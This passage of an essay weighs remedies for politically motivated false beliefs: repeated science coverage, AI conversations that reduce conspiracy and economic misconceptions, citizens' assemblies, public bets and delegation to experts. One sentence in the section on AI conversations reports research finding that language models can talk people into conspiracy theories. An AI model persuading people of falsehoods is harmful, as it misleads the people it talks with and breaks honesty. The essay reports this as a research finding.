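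Accurate information may also need to be repeated. In a 2022 study, Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood surveyed Americans four times after randomly assigning them articles about climate change. Science coverage made beliefs more accurate at first, including among Republicans, but the improvement faded. Reading skeptical opinion articles also weakened it.

### Conversations with an AI

A language model can respond to the homeowner's own reasons for doubt, which a slogan about scientific agreement cannot do. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this approach in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average,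 and the reduction was still there two months later.

Believing a conspiracy theory may not be a sign of loyalty to anyone the believer knows. Political disputes are harder, partly because people may come to see the AI as taking a side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold.

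Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others read this along with true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with no message, 0.93 after the first warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which named no side, had no clear effect.

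The stronger warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. The researchers chose people who had just endorsed a misconception, and some of them would have endorsed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation. Everyone talked to the model, so the experiment could not measure this effect separately. If it accounted for 0.30 points of the drop in each group, the conversation itself moved people 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the stronger one, a loss of 38%. The researchers asked about the misconception again right after the conversation, so they could not tell how long the persuasion or the suspicion lasts.

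The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison consider closest to what theories of motivated reasoning predict. But someone who wants the truth might also question a source more closely after learning that it could be slanted. The warning had no clearly larger effect on strong partisans, on people who most disliked the other party, or on those whose misconception matched their own party's position. If people were defending an identity, at least some of these groups should have reacted more strongly.

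People can also use the technique to spread falsehoods. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and other researchers found that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Warning people that a model is politically biased may therefore protect them from some falsehoods but also make accurate corrections less effective.

### If information works, what are people protecting?

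Graphs, messages about scientific agreement and conversations with an AI have all made people more accurate on average, including people whose side the facts did not favor. Those people had been wrong at least partly because they lacked information or had never heard a good answer to their reasons. These results count against a strong version of the claim that people hold beliefs to protect an identity. Kahan and colleagues, for example, wrote that once a question has become a contest between groups, more information is unlikely to produce agreement and can even increase conflict.

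A weaker version of the loyalty explanation could still be true. People who saw the consensus message readily accepted that scientists agree, but barely changed their own beliefs about the climate. Someone protecting her standing might respond this way, because she can admit what scientists think without leaving her side, but so might someone who distrusts scientists. People may also accept correct information, then stop believing it once they return to friends and news sources that contradict it.

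The experiments also make changing one's mind unusually safe, because nobody the participant knows is listening when she gives in to a chatbot. If the social risk depends on other people finding out, a private conversation lowers that risk as well as providing information. Researchers could test this by telling some participants beforehand that their friends would see their final answers. If the information changed those participants' answers much less, that would be good evidence that people were protecting their relationships.

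### Giving a person's view more weight

Paying survey participants for correct answers usually narrows the gap between the answers of different parties' supporters, but no one pays citizens for accurate beliefs about policy. A citizens' assembly can make accuracy more worthwhile by giving a randomly chosen group of people time to study a question and some influence over the decision.

The homeowner's vote would matter far more in an assembly than in an election. If each of the 98 other members is equally likely to vote either way, there is about an 8% chance that they split evenly and her vote decides the assembly's advice. Suppose the government follows that advice one time in ten, and that the wrong policy would cost her $10,000. Her expected loss from a mistaken vote is then about $80, compared with a tenth of a cent in the national election and the $50 she expected to lose by disagreeing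 with her friends. If most members already agreed, her vote would matter much less.

In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, recommended legalizing abortion. The following year, 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. The case shows that a government may take an assembly's advice seriously, but the dispute was mainly about values, and public opinion was already moving toward legalization.

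The best-known American test concerned opinions on policy more than facts. For America in One Room, held in Texas in 2019, organizers brought together 523 registered voters for a long weekend. They read briefing materials, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts from different sides. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues compared them with a control group that only answered the surveys. Participants' views became much less polarized on the most divisive proposals. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

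Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that, about a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they said they had voted. The researchers attributed this difference to greater political engagement. The lasting difference does not show that participants kept particular factual beliefs.

At a later event, in 2021, about 960 Americans deliberated online about climate and energy, and on most questions their opinions moved toward doing more about climate change. This suggests that people don't always defend their side when they discuss such a subject with opponents.

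Neither American event had any power over policy, so the chance of casting a deciding vote cannot explain the results. Participants received a lot of information. They also had to give reasons to strangers with different politics, and people tend to be more careful when they expect to do that. They were away from the friends who might have objected. Deliberation seems to change people's situation in several helpful ways at once, which may be why it works, but this makes the cause hard to identify. Such events are also expensive, and most citizens will never be invited to one.

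### Public bets

A bet gives a person a direct reward for being right, and a public bet makes it harder for her to deny her prediction later. Caplan noticed that people often become less certain when someone offers them a bet. The best-known public bet on a political question began in 1980, when the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive over the next decade, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich, who had predicted severe shortages, lost and paid Simon $576, but he kept his broader views about overpopulation. A bet can settle only the narrow prediction both sides agreed to, and commodity prices depend on more than population.

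There is some evidence that betting on climate-related events increases people's concern about global warming, their knowledge of it and their support for action. Moran Cerf, Sandra Matz and Malcolm MacIver found these effects in two field studies, reported in *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (2023). The effects depended on how well people's bets turned out in the first study but not in the second. The bettors may have learned simply because they had a reason to follow the news.

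Betting in public can also become a way to show loyalty. Suppose a friend dares the homeowner to bet $100 at even odds that the next five years will be no warmer than the last five, and refusing would cost her the same $50 as openly disagreeing. If she privately thinks her side has a 30% chance of being right, she expects to lose $40 by betting, so she is better off taking the bet. At $200 she would expect to lose $80 and should refuse. Small public bets may therefore reveal less about belief than large or private ones. Many contested questions, such as whether a past gun law reduced crime, also have no future event that would settle them.

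### Leaving the decision to experts

If a society cannot make accuracy benefit most citizens, it can give the decision to people whose careers depend on being right. Some scholars who consider the public prone to error about risk favor moving such decisions to experts insulated from politics. Kahan and colleagues count the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Stephen Breyer among them. Moving the decision makes the homeowner's belief matter less to everyone else but does not change it.

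Central banks are the most studied example. In a 1993 comparison of developed countries, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without worse growth or unemployment. But countries whose citizens dislike inflation may be more likely both to create an independent bank and to keep prices stable, so independence may not be the cause. Central banks also have a goal most people share, whereas people disagree about how much to give up to slow global warming.

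That disagreement is the basis of the democratic objection. Experts can estimate how far the sea will rise, but their training does not qualify them to decide how coastal and inland residents should split the cost of a sea wall. If they decide anyway, citizens who dislike the result cannot vote them out. Experts may also share interests or political views that most of the public does not, and can present a choice about values as if it followed from the science. Delegation may make the original problem worse, because people who feel shut out of a decision have one more reason to distrust the science behind it.

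Kahan also doubts the premise. Since the public accepts the science on most risks, he thinks the few exceptions do not justify taking such decisions away from voters. An agency also stays independent only as long as the politicians who appoint its leaders allow it, as the change to the CDC's website on vaccines and autism shows.

Legislators can limit the objection by delegating only part of a decision. No member of Congress wanted to lose a military base, so the United States had an independent commission draw up a list of unneeded bases to close. Under a procedure adopted in 1990, the president and Congress had to accept or reject the whole list, so members could not trade favors to remove their own bases. Elected officials still set the goal and had the final say. They also agreed that some bases had to close, which made it easier to let someone else choose them. A commission on emissions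 would need a similar agreement about how much to cut.
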